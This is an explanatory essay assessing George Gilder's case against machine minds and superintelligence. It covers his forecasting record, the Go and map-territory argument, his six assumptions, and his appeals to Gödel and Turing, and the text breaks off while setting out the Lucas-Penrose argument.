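# George Gilder's case against machine minds and superintelligence

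## George Gilder's career, outlook and record as a forecaster

George Gilder (born 1939) is an American writer on economics and technology, an investor, and a co-founder of the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle. He holds that computers cannot think or create, because they only rearrange symbols that human minds supply, and that AI works well only where those symbols match the world. He therefore thinks that fears of machines outgrowing humanity rest on a mistake about what a computer is. He made this case in *Life After Google* (2018), a full-length book mostly about the internet business, and again in *Gaming AI*, which the Discovery Institute's own press published in October 2020. *Gaming AI* is about 64 pages long and disputes six assumptions that Gilder attributes to AI researchers.

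Gilder denies that superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, is possible. People who expect it often speak of the singularity, the predicted point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or merge with human minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates that point to 2045. Both of Gilder's books came out before ChatGPT, when the most famous AI systems played board games. The field now centres on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and underlie ChatGPT and similar systems.

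### From speechwriting to the microchip

Gilder began his career in politics, writing speeches in the 1960s for Nelson Rockefeller, George Romney and Richard Nixon. In the 1970s he became known as an opponent of feminism. *Wealth and Poverty* (1981) sold more than a million copies and made him famous. It defended supply-side economics, the doctrine that lower taxes and freer enterprise raise output. His publicity describes him as President Reagan's most quoted living author. David Gerard tried to trace that claim in *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a hostile but well-informed review of *Life After Google*, and found a single unsupported sentence in a *New Yorker* profile from 2000.

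Gilder turned to technology with *Microcosm* (1989), a book about the semiconductor industry. He owed much of its physics to Carver Mead, the chip designer who named Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The book's theme is what Gilder calls the "overthrow of matter". A chip is mostly processed sand, which costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the chip's value lies in its design. Gilder concluded that wealth comes almost entirely from ideas rather than materials. This is a reasonable economic point about chips, though he went on to base many further claims on it.

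Gilder and his college roommate Bruce Chapman founded the Discovery Institute in 1990 according to Gerard, or 1991 according to others. It first published papers on economics but soon became the leading promoter of intelligent design, the claim that a rational agent designed living things and that evolution alone did not produce them. The institute also runs Mind Matters, a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, and backs COSM, a technology conference built around Gilder. Mind Matters' *COSM 2024*, an announcement of that year's meeting, listed Mead as a speaker and offered subscribers a ticket for $1,150. The site seeks donations from readers in the name of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Because of these ties, praise for Gilder's arguments on Mind Matters is not independent support, though the ties don't make his arguments wrong.

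### The materialist superstition

Gilder opposes what he calls the "materialist superstition", the belief that nothing exists except matter and the laws of physics and chemistry. In *Life After Google* he blames it for keeping "the entire Google generation" from understanding mind and creation. He argues, roughly, that information is distinct from whatever carries it. Chemistry can explain the ink in a written sentence but not the sentence itself, which needs an author. In his view a computer is likewise matter that carries somebody's design, so anything new in its output must trace back to the designer. Proponents of intelligent design apply much the same reasoning to living cells, with God or some other intelligence as the designer.

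The doubtful step in Gilder's argument is from "a human designed this system" to "this system cannot produce anything its designer did not put there". A reader can accept that ink does not explain a sentence and still doubt that step. Gerard thinks Gilder assumes it. He quotes the line "A machine by definition lacks consciousness" and replies that Gilder has defined consciousness as whatever a machine cannot have. That criticism is fair to the quoted passage, but Gilder also claims support from mathematics, chiefly from Kurt Gödel and Claude Shannon, which should be assessed separately from his religious beliefs.

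The meaning of the phrase has also changed. Gilder (2026), in *Freedom and the Future*, a review of the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's *How Progress Ends*, defines the materialist superstition as the belief that resources are finite and running out, and need constant regulation by experts. The two meanings fit together if one accepts the premise of *Microcosm* that wealth is knowledge, because then only a shortage of ideas can limit it. But they are different claims, and many people who expect superintelligence reject the fear of running out of resources while believing that brains are entirely physical. The older meaning persists in the same review, where Gilder writes that no advance in physics, chemistry or biology has given the slightest insight into the sources of consciousness or the nature of intelligence.

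### *Life After Google*

Much of *Life After Google* is about business, and Gilder summarised that part in an August 2018 interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. He accused Google of repeating an error of Karl Marx. Marx, as Gilder reads him, believed that the industrial revolution had solved the problem of production for good and left only the question of how to share out the results. Google's leaders, he said, believe the same of AI, expecting machines to eclipse human minds and everyone else to retire to the beach on a guaranteed income. Gerard objects that nobody else treats this belief about production as the defining point of Marxism. Gilder's commercial forecast still depends partly on his view of AI, because a company that plans on machines taking over the work of invention has a bad plan if they cannot do it.

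Gilder next criticised free services. Sellers learn from prices what customers value, and in his economics growth is a form of learning that depends on such signals. A company that gives away search and email loses those signals. It also owes its users less, including less security, since they have paid nothing. A favourable review of the book on the website Fourmilab compares the provider of a free service to a factory manager in a planned economy, who can't know how many shoes to make. The comparison fits Google's users but not its advertisers, who pay and whose bids carry information. Google therefore has reason to serve advertisers better than users, which is a serious criticism but doesn't imply that the company will fail.

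Gilder also argued that the large data centre was near the end of its life. He gave several reasons:

- Power and cooling were becoming hard to find, which is why Google had built at The Dalles in Oregon, beside a dam with cheap electricity and cold water.
- Adding more data brought smaller and smaller improvements.
- Bell's Law, a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Gordon Bell, implied that a change was due. If computing power doubles every year, ten years multiply it about a thousandfold (2 to the tenth power is 1,024), and a change of that size calls for a new architecture. Gilder had hailed cloud computing as the new architecture in 2006, so by 2018 its decade was up.

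He expected the "cryptocosm", his name for an internet founded on blockchains, to replace it. A blockchain is a shared ledger. Many computers keep copies and follow common rules for adding to it, so no single operator can quietly change past entries. Each person would hold a private key, a secret number that proves identity much as DNA does, and would keep personal data at home, revealing only what a transaction required. Idle computers and phones around the world would pool their capacity to do the work of the data centres, which would end up abandoned like the aluminium plants near The Dalles.

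Gerard's main technical objection is that Gilder never shows how this could work at scale. Participants in an open blockchain check and store one another's transactions, so adding computers means more copying, not proportionally more capacity. Engineers call the resulting conflict between openness, speed and security the blockchain trilemma. Gilder discusses Google's scaling problems at length but does not mention this one. Gerard adds that even an admiring reviewer at RealClearMarkets was disappointed by how badly the book argues for blockchain. This looks like the weakest point in the book's business argument. The problems Gilder found in data centres may well have been real, but they gave no reason to think that blockchains in particular would replace them.

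### How the forecasts turned out

Gilder's reputation as a forecaster rests mainly on *Life After Television*, which first appeared in 1990. The 1994 edition predicted that the most common personal computer of the next decade would be a digital cellular phone, "as portable as a watch and as personal as a wallet", that would recognise speech, navigate streets and collect the mail. The prediction was impressive, though its timing was a little optimistic, since the iPhone did not arrive until 2007. He called the device a "teleputer", but he described its function correctly while the television industry was ignoring the idea. Gerard, a critic of Gilder, also credits the book with foreseeing work from home over video. The book was wrong about advertising, as Fourmilab recalls, in forecasting that nobody on networked computers would have to see an unwanted advertisement. Advertising came to pay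 for most of what people do on the device he foresaw, and he attacked that business model in 2018.

*Telecosm* (2000) predicted that fibre optics and better wireless would drive the cost of carrying data towards zero. This was about right as engineering but disastrous as investment advice. Gilder picked telecom stocks in his newsletter, and when the bubble burst he and his subscribers, in Gerard's phrase, "lost their shirts". Gerard thinks Gilder's main error was being years early. That may be too kind, because the subscribers were paying for help with timing and choosing companies, which a correct forecast of bandwidth in 2015 did not give them in 2002.

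*The Silicon Eye* (2005) was about Foveon, a company with a new kind of image sensor for digital cameras. According to the book's subtitle, Foveon aimed to make all current computers, cameras and cell phones obsolete. It did not succeed, and phone makers never adopted the sensor.

On the eve of the Hoover interview in 2018, the stock market valued Google at about $870 billion, and Gilder said the company was having a nervous breakdown. The fairest time to test that claim is after a bad week for the company, such as one in late October 2026. Quasim (2026), in *Alphabet loses nearly $500 billion in market value*, reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell nearly 13% in a day after disappointing results. That would leave Alphabet worth roughly $3.3 trillion, still almost four times the 2018 level. Its data centres have not declined as the aluminium plants did. Alphabet expected to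 spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects, more than double the year before. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, adds that the company's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031.

Google's advertising business is also still growing, although Gilder said its smartphone business had reached "the end of the line". Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts quarterly revenue from search and related services at $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, and says the number of queries grew at its fastest rate in five years. Cloud revenue, which comes from renting out the data centres Gilder had written off, rose 103% to $30.71 billion.

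Some of Gilder's predictions have held up better. He said that Google would try to turn from a search engine into an "answer man in the sky", and that this would strain its business. Google now offers AI Mode, which answers questions directly, and Quasim reports that Google's chief business officer told investors it was reducing revenue from the advertisements beside ordinary results. Building data centres has also pushed Alphabet's free cash flow below zero for two quarters running. Some of this strain comes from where Gilder said it would, but demand for AI is causing it, and the company has so far responded by building more data centres.

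The blockchain half of the forecast has done worse. Gilder had presented the start-up Blockstack as the basis of a new internet. By the time of Gerard's review, around 2022, it had become a platform for city-branded currencies, one of which, MiamiCoin, had collapsed within months of its launch. Gilder had also praised initial coin offerings, which raise money by selling new digital tokens, but that market had collapsed after regulators brought fraud cases. Blockchain firms employed about 18,000 software developers, or 0.07% of the world's total. Google's Gemini app, which runs from central data centres, has passed a billion users. The successor to the cloud, which Gilder's own ten-year timetable put at about 2016, has not arrived.

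Gilder's record suggests that he is good at seeing what hardware will make possible and much worse at predicting which companies will profit, or when. His claim that machines cannot think is about what hardware can never do, and none of the successes above was a forecast of that kind.

### Wafers in place of chips

Since 2024 Gilder has promoted a different successor to the data centre, wafer-scale computing. His *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece of 3 November 2025, *The Microchip Era Is About to End* (Gilder, 2025), starts from the way factories make chips. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern through a mask onto a disc of silicon, the wafer, which is later cut into chips. Optics limit each exposure to about 800 square millimetres, known as the reticle limit. An AI system too big for one chip has to run on thousands of them, which spend time and power passing data back and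 forth. Wafer-scale computing avoids much of this traffic by leaving the wafer whole and making it a single processor.

His leading example is Cerebras, a Californian company whose WSE-3 wafer has about four trillion transistors. Gilder says this is 14 times as many as Nvidia's Blackwell chip has, although his own figure of 208 billion for Nvidia's latest chips makes it about 19 times. He expects stacks of these wafers to shrink a data centre to the size of a box. Mind Matters' *George Gilder* reports that he said at COSM two weeks later that wafer-scale computing would eventually affect the world economy as much as the smartphone had, but he gave no date.

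The engineering argument is sound as far as it goes, but Gilder also has a commercial interest in it. He edits an investment newsletter, *Gilder's Moonshots*, and the *Claremont Review* describes him as a venture capitalist. The *Journal* identified him only by his book *Life After Capitalism*. On the day the *Journal* piece appeared, Gilder (2025) wrote in another financial newsletter, in a piece titled *The Wafer-Scale Breakthrough*, that a small American foundry, which he did not name, stood to gain from the change. He added that government stakes in such firms had sent their shares up within hours or days, and a link to his full analysis followed. The two pieces also differ in emphasis. In the *Journal* he wrote that industrial policy nearly always favours industries facing obsolescence, but he told the newsletter's readers that President Trump had "earned latitude for exceptional measures"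 and that the microchip era still had a climax to come before wafers took over.

Gilder also hopes that wafers will free the United States from Asian supply chains. He thinks export controls have failed because cutting off Chinese customers hurt American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, while Chinese production of such equipment grew by 30% to 40% a year, compared with about 10% in the United States. He would rather move beyond the microchip than protect the existing industry. Multibeam, a company founded by the chip-equipment pioneer David Lam, writes circuits with electron beams and so avoids the reticle limit. Gilder takes this to mean that America could do without China "or even Taiwan". That is a long way off. Multibeam had demonstrated its method on 8-inch wafers, while the leading optical machines print on 12-inch ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the WSE-3 for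 Cerebras.

A year later, investors have not adopted Gilder's view. He put Nvidia's value at around $5 trillion in November 2025, and The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026) put it at $4.93 trillion on 30 October 2026. Cerebras went public in May 2026 at $185 a share. By the end of November, its shares had fallen about 46% from that price and the company was worth about $24 billion, roughly 1/200 of Nvidia's value, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). Cerebras does have a real business, with forecast revenue of $940 million to $960 million for the year and partners including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

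Cerebras's share price jumped on 1 December because of an agreement with Nvidia. The two companies will divide the work of running AI models, with Nvidia's chips processing the user's prompt and Cerebras's wafers generating the reply. The agreement supports Gilder's view that wafers do some jobs better than chips, but it also means that the leading wafer-scale company now sells its product for use alongside microchips.

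## Maps, territories and the lesson of Go

Gilder's central argument in *Gaming AI* is about Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Gilder disagrees with the many people who took this as a sign that machines would soon overtake humans at other things, because he thinks Go is unlike almost everything else people do.

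Gilder explains the difference in terms of a map (a set of symbols) and its territory (the real thing the symbols describe). He told the computer engineer Robert J. Marks, in an interview for Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?*, that in Go "the symbols and the objects are the same". A computer's record of where the stones lie includes everything that matters to the game, whereas a road map of California leaves out nearly everything about the state, and some of what it shows is already out of date when someone uses it.

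The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In board games symbols and objects coincide, so a machine that handles the symbols well plays the game well.
2. Everywhere else there is a gap between symbols and objects.
3. Only a mind that interprets the symbols can cross the gap.
4. Computers have no such mind.
5. So success at Go is no evidence that computers can match human intelligence in the wider world, and in fact they never will.

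The first two premises seem mostly right. The third does most of the work, and it is much harder to defend.

In a passage that appears in Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines*, Gilder writes that when people ignore the gap, it "fills up with noise", meaning hidden assumptions, bias and manipulation. People make mistakes too, but many separate minds read the same symbols and correct one another. A single system that has learned from everyone's data would repeat the same mistake everywhere. This is a sensible worry about relying on one AI system, whether or not machines can think.

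### How AlphaGo won

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). AlphaGo combined two main neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program's outputs are good.

The policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network was trained on games of self-play to estimate who would win from a given position.

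The search then played out possible futures. At each step it chose the move with the highest score, which was the average result the move had led to so far plus a bonus. The bonus was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tried likely moves first, and their bonus shrank as it explored them. After many thousands of these simulations, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned from the rules and self-play, without any human games, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

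Gilder attributes computers' success at Go to speed. He told Marks that a computer that can run Go games at "billions of cycles a second" will obviously beat a human. But computers had been fast for decades and still lost to professionals. Go has around 10^170 legal positions, far too many to search. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo, in its first match against a professional, evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov. AlphaGo's main advance was in judging positions, and nobody had written those judgements into the program.

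Go did differ from most real-world problems in that AlphaGo could easily play millions of practice games, and every one ended with a definite winner. This is probably a better way to state Gilder's contrast than "the map is the territory", because it identifies what the learning method needed.

### Peirce's interpretant and Gilder's

Gilder takes his third premise from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who held that meaning involves three things: a sign, its object and an interpretant. Mind Matters illustrates this with a carton of eggs. The eggs are the object, the number 12 is the symbol, and the person counting is the interpretant. Gilder also uses "interpretant" to mean the mind that reads the symbol.

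Peirce used the word "interpretant" differently. In about 1897 he wrote that a sign creates an equivalent or more developed sign in somebody's mind, and he called this second sign "the interpretant of the first sign." By this definition, the interpretant is the thought "a dozen", not the person who has it. In a 1908 letter to the philosopher Victoria Welby, Peirce defined the interpretant as an effect "upon a person", but called those words a "sop to Cerberus" because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. His theory therefore leaves open whether something inside a machine could be an interpretant. Gilder may still be right that it couldn't, but he needs a separate argument.

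Peirce would have partly agreed with Gilder. In an 1887 article, *Logical Machines*, he wrote that every machine is "destitute of all originality". But that claim about originality doesn't follow from his account of signs.

Gilder's treatment of Go also contains a tension. In passages of the book that appear in Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (2020), he points out that the players are, physically, only arranging smooth little stones. The rest depends on somebody interpreting them: "With no interpretant, there is no strategy and no symbolic meaning." He concludes that Go symbolizes AI's "futility" as a model of intelligence. But AlphaGo, which by his account has no interpretant, beat Lee Sedol. If he is right about that, lacking an interpretant doesn't limit how well a program plays.

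Gilder could reply that the win counts as a win only because people care about Go. That is plausible as a claim about meaning, but it gives no reason to expect a machine without an interpretant to fail at a task. Most people define superintelligence by the tasks a machine can do.

### The six assumptions

Near the end of *Gaming AI*, Gilder lists six assumptions that he says believers in the singularity share. Kadykalo's (2021) review of the book, *Artificial Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*, gives all six in Gilder's wording. Two Mind Matters articles that explain the book to a wider audience, *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn’t Follow Our Rules* and *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans*, supply some of the objections.

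| Assumption | What believers hold, according to Gilder | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | A computer can deterministically model a brain. | A complete map of a brain's connections would still not tell us what its signals mean. |
| Big data | More data is always better, and the returns never diminish. | Data describes the past, with small errors that a large system multiplies. |
| Binary reality | Symbols in the computer have reliable links to objects in the world. | This holds in games. Elsewhere a mind has to apply the symbols. |
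| Ergodicity | In the world, the same inputs always produce the same outputs. | The world keeps producing surprises. |
| Locality | People respond only to the physical forces acting directly on them. | People act on memories, imagined outcomes and events far away. |
| Digital time | Time is objective and moves in discrete steps. | Time may be continuous, with infinite gradations between any two ticks of a clock. |

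Gilder's main evidence for the first of these is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons and 7,000 connections between them. Mapping the connections took ten years. Anthony Stretton, who has studied nematode nerves for four decades, told Gilder that the map does not explain how the worm's brain works, and joked that in many ways he had known more about it when he started.

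The example shows that a wiring diagram is not enough. Among other things, it omits how strong each connection is and how the strengths change. But Gilder's claim that only the worm's nervous system has been mapped in detail is out of date. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024), by Philip Shiu and colleagues, describes a simple simulation built from that map. The simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. This falls far short of explaining a fly, but it is more than one would expect from Stretton's joke.

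It is also unclear why AI should depend on understanding brains. In a passage reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil describes reverse engineering the brain as the plan for reaching human-level machines, but DeepMind and the companies that build language models have mostly not followed that plan. Their networks are loosely inspired by neurons, but they get their abilities from training.

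The other assumptions look even less necessary:

- AI researchers do not believe that returns to data never diminish. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training data and nothing else is holding the model back. Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by about 6%. Starting from a billion words, the first doubling takes another billion and the tenth takes another 512 billion. That paper came out nine months before *Gaming AI*.
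- Builders can manage with links between symbols and objects that are fairly reliable and that new measurements can correct. They don't need perfect ones.
- A person's memories and plans are in the person's brain, so acting on them is compatible with every cause being local. Computers can also store the past and weigh imagined futures. AlphaGo's search did little else.
- Discrete steps can capture a continuous process very well. Claude Shannon, whom Gilder admires, proved that samples taken at more than twice a signal's highest frequency are enough to reconstruct the signal exactly. Compact discs take 44,100 samples a second for this reason.

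Someone who expects machines to equal human minds does need a weaker version of the modelling assumption, that for each thing the brain does, some possible machine could do it too. Gilder also rejects this version, but the worm example doesn't disprove it.

One of the believers Gilder has in mind is the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In Kadykalo's summary, Harari's *Homo Deus* predicts that self-driving transport, social networks and cyborg superhumans will add up to a transcendent artificial mind. Harari wrote that "Organisms are algorithms", a line quoted in a critical review in the journal Inference. But Public Discourse (2018), an online journal, notes that he closes the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms, and what will happen to society when algorithms are highly intelligent but not conscious. Harari's forecast therefore doesn't require conscious machines, and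 much of it could still come true even if computers lack consciousness, as Gilder argues. Mind Matters (2026) criticises the algorithmic view of humans more directly, but refers readers to a book by Marks for the reasons.

### What ergodicity means

Gilder also misuses a mathematical term in the fourth assumption. In another part of the conversation with Marks, in Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* (2020), he links "specific levels of ergodicity" with the expectation that a given input will always produce the same output. That property is called determinism, whereas a process is ergodic if one long run has the same averages as many parallel runs.

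Tossing a fair coin is ergodic but not deterministic. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the average will be very close to 1/2 whether one person tosses a coin a million times or a million people each toss a coin once. The process isn't deterministic because the same action gives heads one time and tails the next.

Suppose half the coins in a bag have heads on both sides and half have tails on both sides. Someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. Every toss after the first is predictable, so "same inputs, same outputs" holds for that coin. But its long-run share of heads is either 1 or 0, while the average share across many people who each draw a coin is 1/2, so the process is not ergodic. A process can therefore have either property without the other.

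Gilder's objection can be made without the word. *Gilder, George*, a review of the book on the investor site Investing by the Books, restates it as the claim that in the real world the same inputs often give different outputs. That is true, and AI builders agree. A language model predicts a probability for every word that might come next, because people continue the same sentence in different ways. When the model writes, the software usually draws the next word at random according to those probabilities. If "river" has a probability of 0.6 and "road" 0.3, the same prompt will produce "river" about six times in ten and "road" about three.

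A system that deals in probabilities doesn't assume that the world is deterministic, which is the assumption in Gilder's list. This is true even though the machine itself could be called deterministic, since a programmer can make its replies repeat by fixing the starting point of the random-number generator. Gilder also objects to randomness, which he called "minus information" in the Hoover Institution interview, but that objection bears on whether machines can be creative.

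Machine learning does make a related assumption, that new cases will resemble the training data. This assumption often fails, and models then tend to perform worse. Gilder's remark that AI sees the world in a "rearview mirror" fairly describes this problem, and most researchers would accept it.

### Cars, proteins and coloured grids

If only a mind can cross the gap between map and territory, machines should do badly wherever the world departs from their data. Gilder's test case in 2020 was the driverless car. As Kadykalo reports his argument, the car cannot rely on yesterday's map because it will meet animals, fog, ice and human drivers. Gilder thought the Chinese had recognized this and were changing the territory instead, by building what amounted to a virtual railroad. Mind Matters expected progress at Level 4, where a car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions, but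 regarded Level 5, where it can drive anywhere a person could, as always said to be coming soon.

Six years later, the distinction between the levels has held up well. Waymo, which Alphabet owns along with Google, opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, the month *Gaming AI* came out. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its Level 4 cars work in areas the company has mapped in advance, and nobody sells a Level 5 car.

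But the map shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, not the cyclist who swerves or the van parked across a junction. The cars deal with these by sensing them and predicting what they will do, without a passenger or remote driver interpreting each one. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested the cars hard by putting out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also said some cars stopped to ask remote staff for confirmation, and requests came in faster than staff could answer, so cars blocked streets and the company suspended service. Gilder could fairly point to the calls for help. Still, the cars handled most of those junctions alone, which should not be possible if "only a mind can cross the gap".

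Protein design is further from Go, because only a physical test, not a set of rules inside a computer, can settle whether a protein binds to its target. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that proteins based on its general-purpose model's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). The 89% failure rate shows how wide the gap between the symbols and the chemistry still is. Specialised biology models also helped, and people ran the laboratory tests. But a random protein would almost never bind to a chosen target, so an 11% success rate means that the symbols captured something real about the chemistry.

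Gilder's most recent evidence, in his summer 2026 review of Frey's book, is language models' scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Following Frey, Gilder writes that language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero, with GPT-4 at around 5%.

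The figures are about right for those years, but they had been out of date for a year and a half when the review came out. In December 2024 Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. (OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the test's public examples.) Chollet's team released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and models at the time scored in single digits. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on it. A third version, which consists of small interactive games without instructions, came out in March 2026, and leading models scored below 1% at its launch. That version would have supported Gilder's case better, although near-zero scores at a launch have not lasted long so far. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already observed that many prominent claims about what AI can't do were "quickly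 falsified".

ARC is an odd test for Gilder to choose. Its coloured grids are as self-contained as a Go board, so by his theory machines ought to find them easy. Low scores on it were evidence that language models handled new problems badly, which has little to do with his distinction between maps and territories.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Researchers who don't share Gilder's philosophy offer better support for his case. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a dependable way to check the answer, such as by running code against a set of tests. Developers can then train a model much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo, by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding success. There is no comparable way to check whether a school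 is run well or a research question is worthwhile.

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor described a clear case of a map that matched the data but missed the territory. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was accurate in its developer's tests but far less accurate in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records that is an excellent sign of sepsis, but by the time it appears on a real ward, the doctor already suspects the disease.

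The chasm falls roughly where Gilder's theory predicts, with Go and similar tasks on one side and most of life on the other. But the explanation differs from his, because a shortage of good feedback is a practical obstacle whose size varies from task to task. Protein design falls in between, since a laboratory can check the answer, though slowly and at some expense. Kapoor and colleagues also regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

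Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest another cause for the unevenness. AI systems learn from human behaviour, mostly in the form of text, but some brain functions that shape behaviour are hard to infer from it alone. Their list includes lifelong learning, common-sense reasoning and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They add that existing benchmarks mostly measure skills AI has already mastered, which would make it look more complete than it is. Gilder could agree with much of this. But Mineault and colleagues attribute the problem to a missing training signal and propose research to supply it, whereas Gilder thinks no amount of training could solve the problem.

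## Gödel, Turing, Shannon and whether a machine can create

Gilder thinks mathematicians settled the limits of AI decades before anyone trained a large neural network. In a passage of *Life After Google* that Gerard quotes, Gilder writes that Peirce, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing, Emil Post and Gregory Chaitin disproved the idea of a future belonging to machines "on the most fundamental level of mathematical logic itself". Gerard replies that they didn't, and he is right, but some of what they did prove sounds quite like what Gilder says.

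His argument from logic has five steps:

1. Every logical system depends on propositions that it cannot prove.
2. A computer is a logical system, so it depends on something outside itself.
3. Turing called this outside thing an "oracle". It gives the computer instructions and judges its outputs.
4. Only human minds can do that.
5. So computers will always need human minds and cannot replace them.

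### What Gödel proved

Gödel, an Austrian logician, announced his first incompleteness theorem in 1930, when he was 24. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of a precise language, some axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* says that for any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, there are statements in the system's own language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

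Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs. He then built a sentence, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F did prove G, F could confirm by simple arithmetic that the proof existed, and so would also prove G's negation. A consistent F can't prove both, so it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

Gilder's version of Gödel's theorem is that "every logical system necessarily depends on propositions that cannot be proved within the system", as quoted in *Google Verses Gödel* (2018), an admiring blog post. "Every" is wrong because arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is Alfred Tarski's version of elementary geometry. "Depends" is also wrong because a system depends on its axioms, and it can prove each of those in one line. G is true and F can't prove it, but F doesn't depend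 on it.

Gödel's second theorem is closer to what Gilder wants. It shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so anyone who trusts F needs grounds from outside it. But those grounds can come from another formal system. For instance, standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and a computer can work in either system.

The theorem also probably doesn't limit what an AI system can write. Gerard quotes the logician Torkel Franzén, who points out that "human thought" has no formally defined language, axioms or rules of inference, so it makes no sense to apply the theorem to it. Much the same is true of a language model's replies, which can include guesses, contradictions and claims the model has no way of proving.

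### Turing's oracle and Church's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no single program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Many methods still work for some programs, and it is easy to prove, for example, that a program for counting to ten will stop. Gilder overstates Turing's result when he takes it to mean that programs "could not even be proved to reach any conclusion" (quoted in Rowland's *Crossing the Great Divide*, 2019).

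Turing introduced the oracle three years later, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He imagined a computer that could pause and put a question to a device that always answered correctly, even though no computer could answer all questions of that kind. Calculemus' *Alan Turing* quotes him declining to describe the device further, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". The idea, which has nothing to do with writing programs, lets mathematicians compare unsolvable problems by asking which would become solvable given the answers to another. Turing also showed that a computer with an oracle faces new problems that it can't solve.

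A human programmer is not an oracle in this sense, since nobody can reliably tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Calculemus, however, mentions a reading closer to Gilder's, in which the oracle stands for the intuition that lets a mathematician see that a Gödel sentence is true. That reading would support Gilder's case only if human intuition were always right about such sentences.

Turing's 1936 paper mentions "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator picks the next step. He set them aside and built his theory on automatic machines, which need no operator.

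Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the basic logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is logically valid. He also proposed a mathematical definition of calculation, which, together with Turing's work, led to the view that a computer can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Neither the proof nor this view gives human minds an advantage over machines.

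### Do human minds escape the limit?

Gilder needs one more premise, that human minds are free of the limits that Gödel and Turing found. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed his own version. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of Penrose's reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures all of my reasoning.
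2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to falsehoods, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But by Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. So I can do something that F′ can't, which contradicts the supposition.

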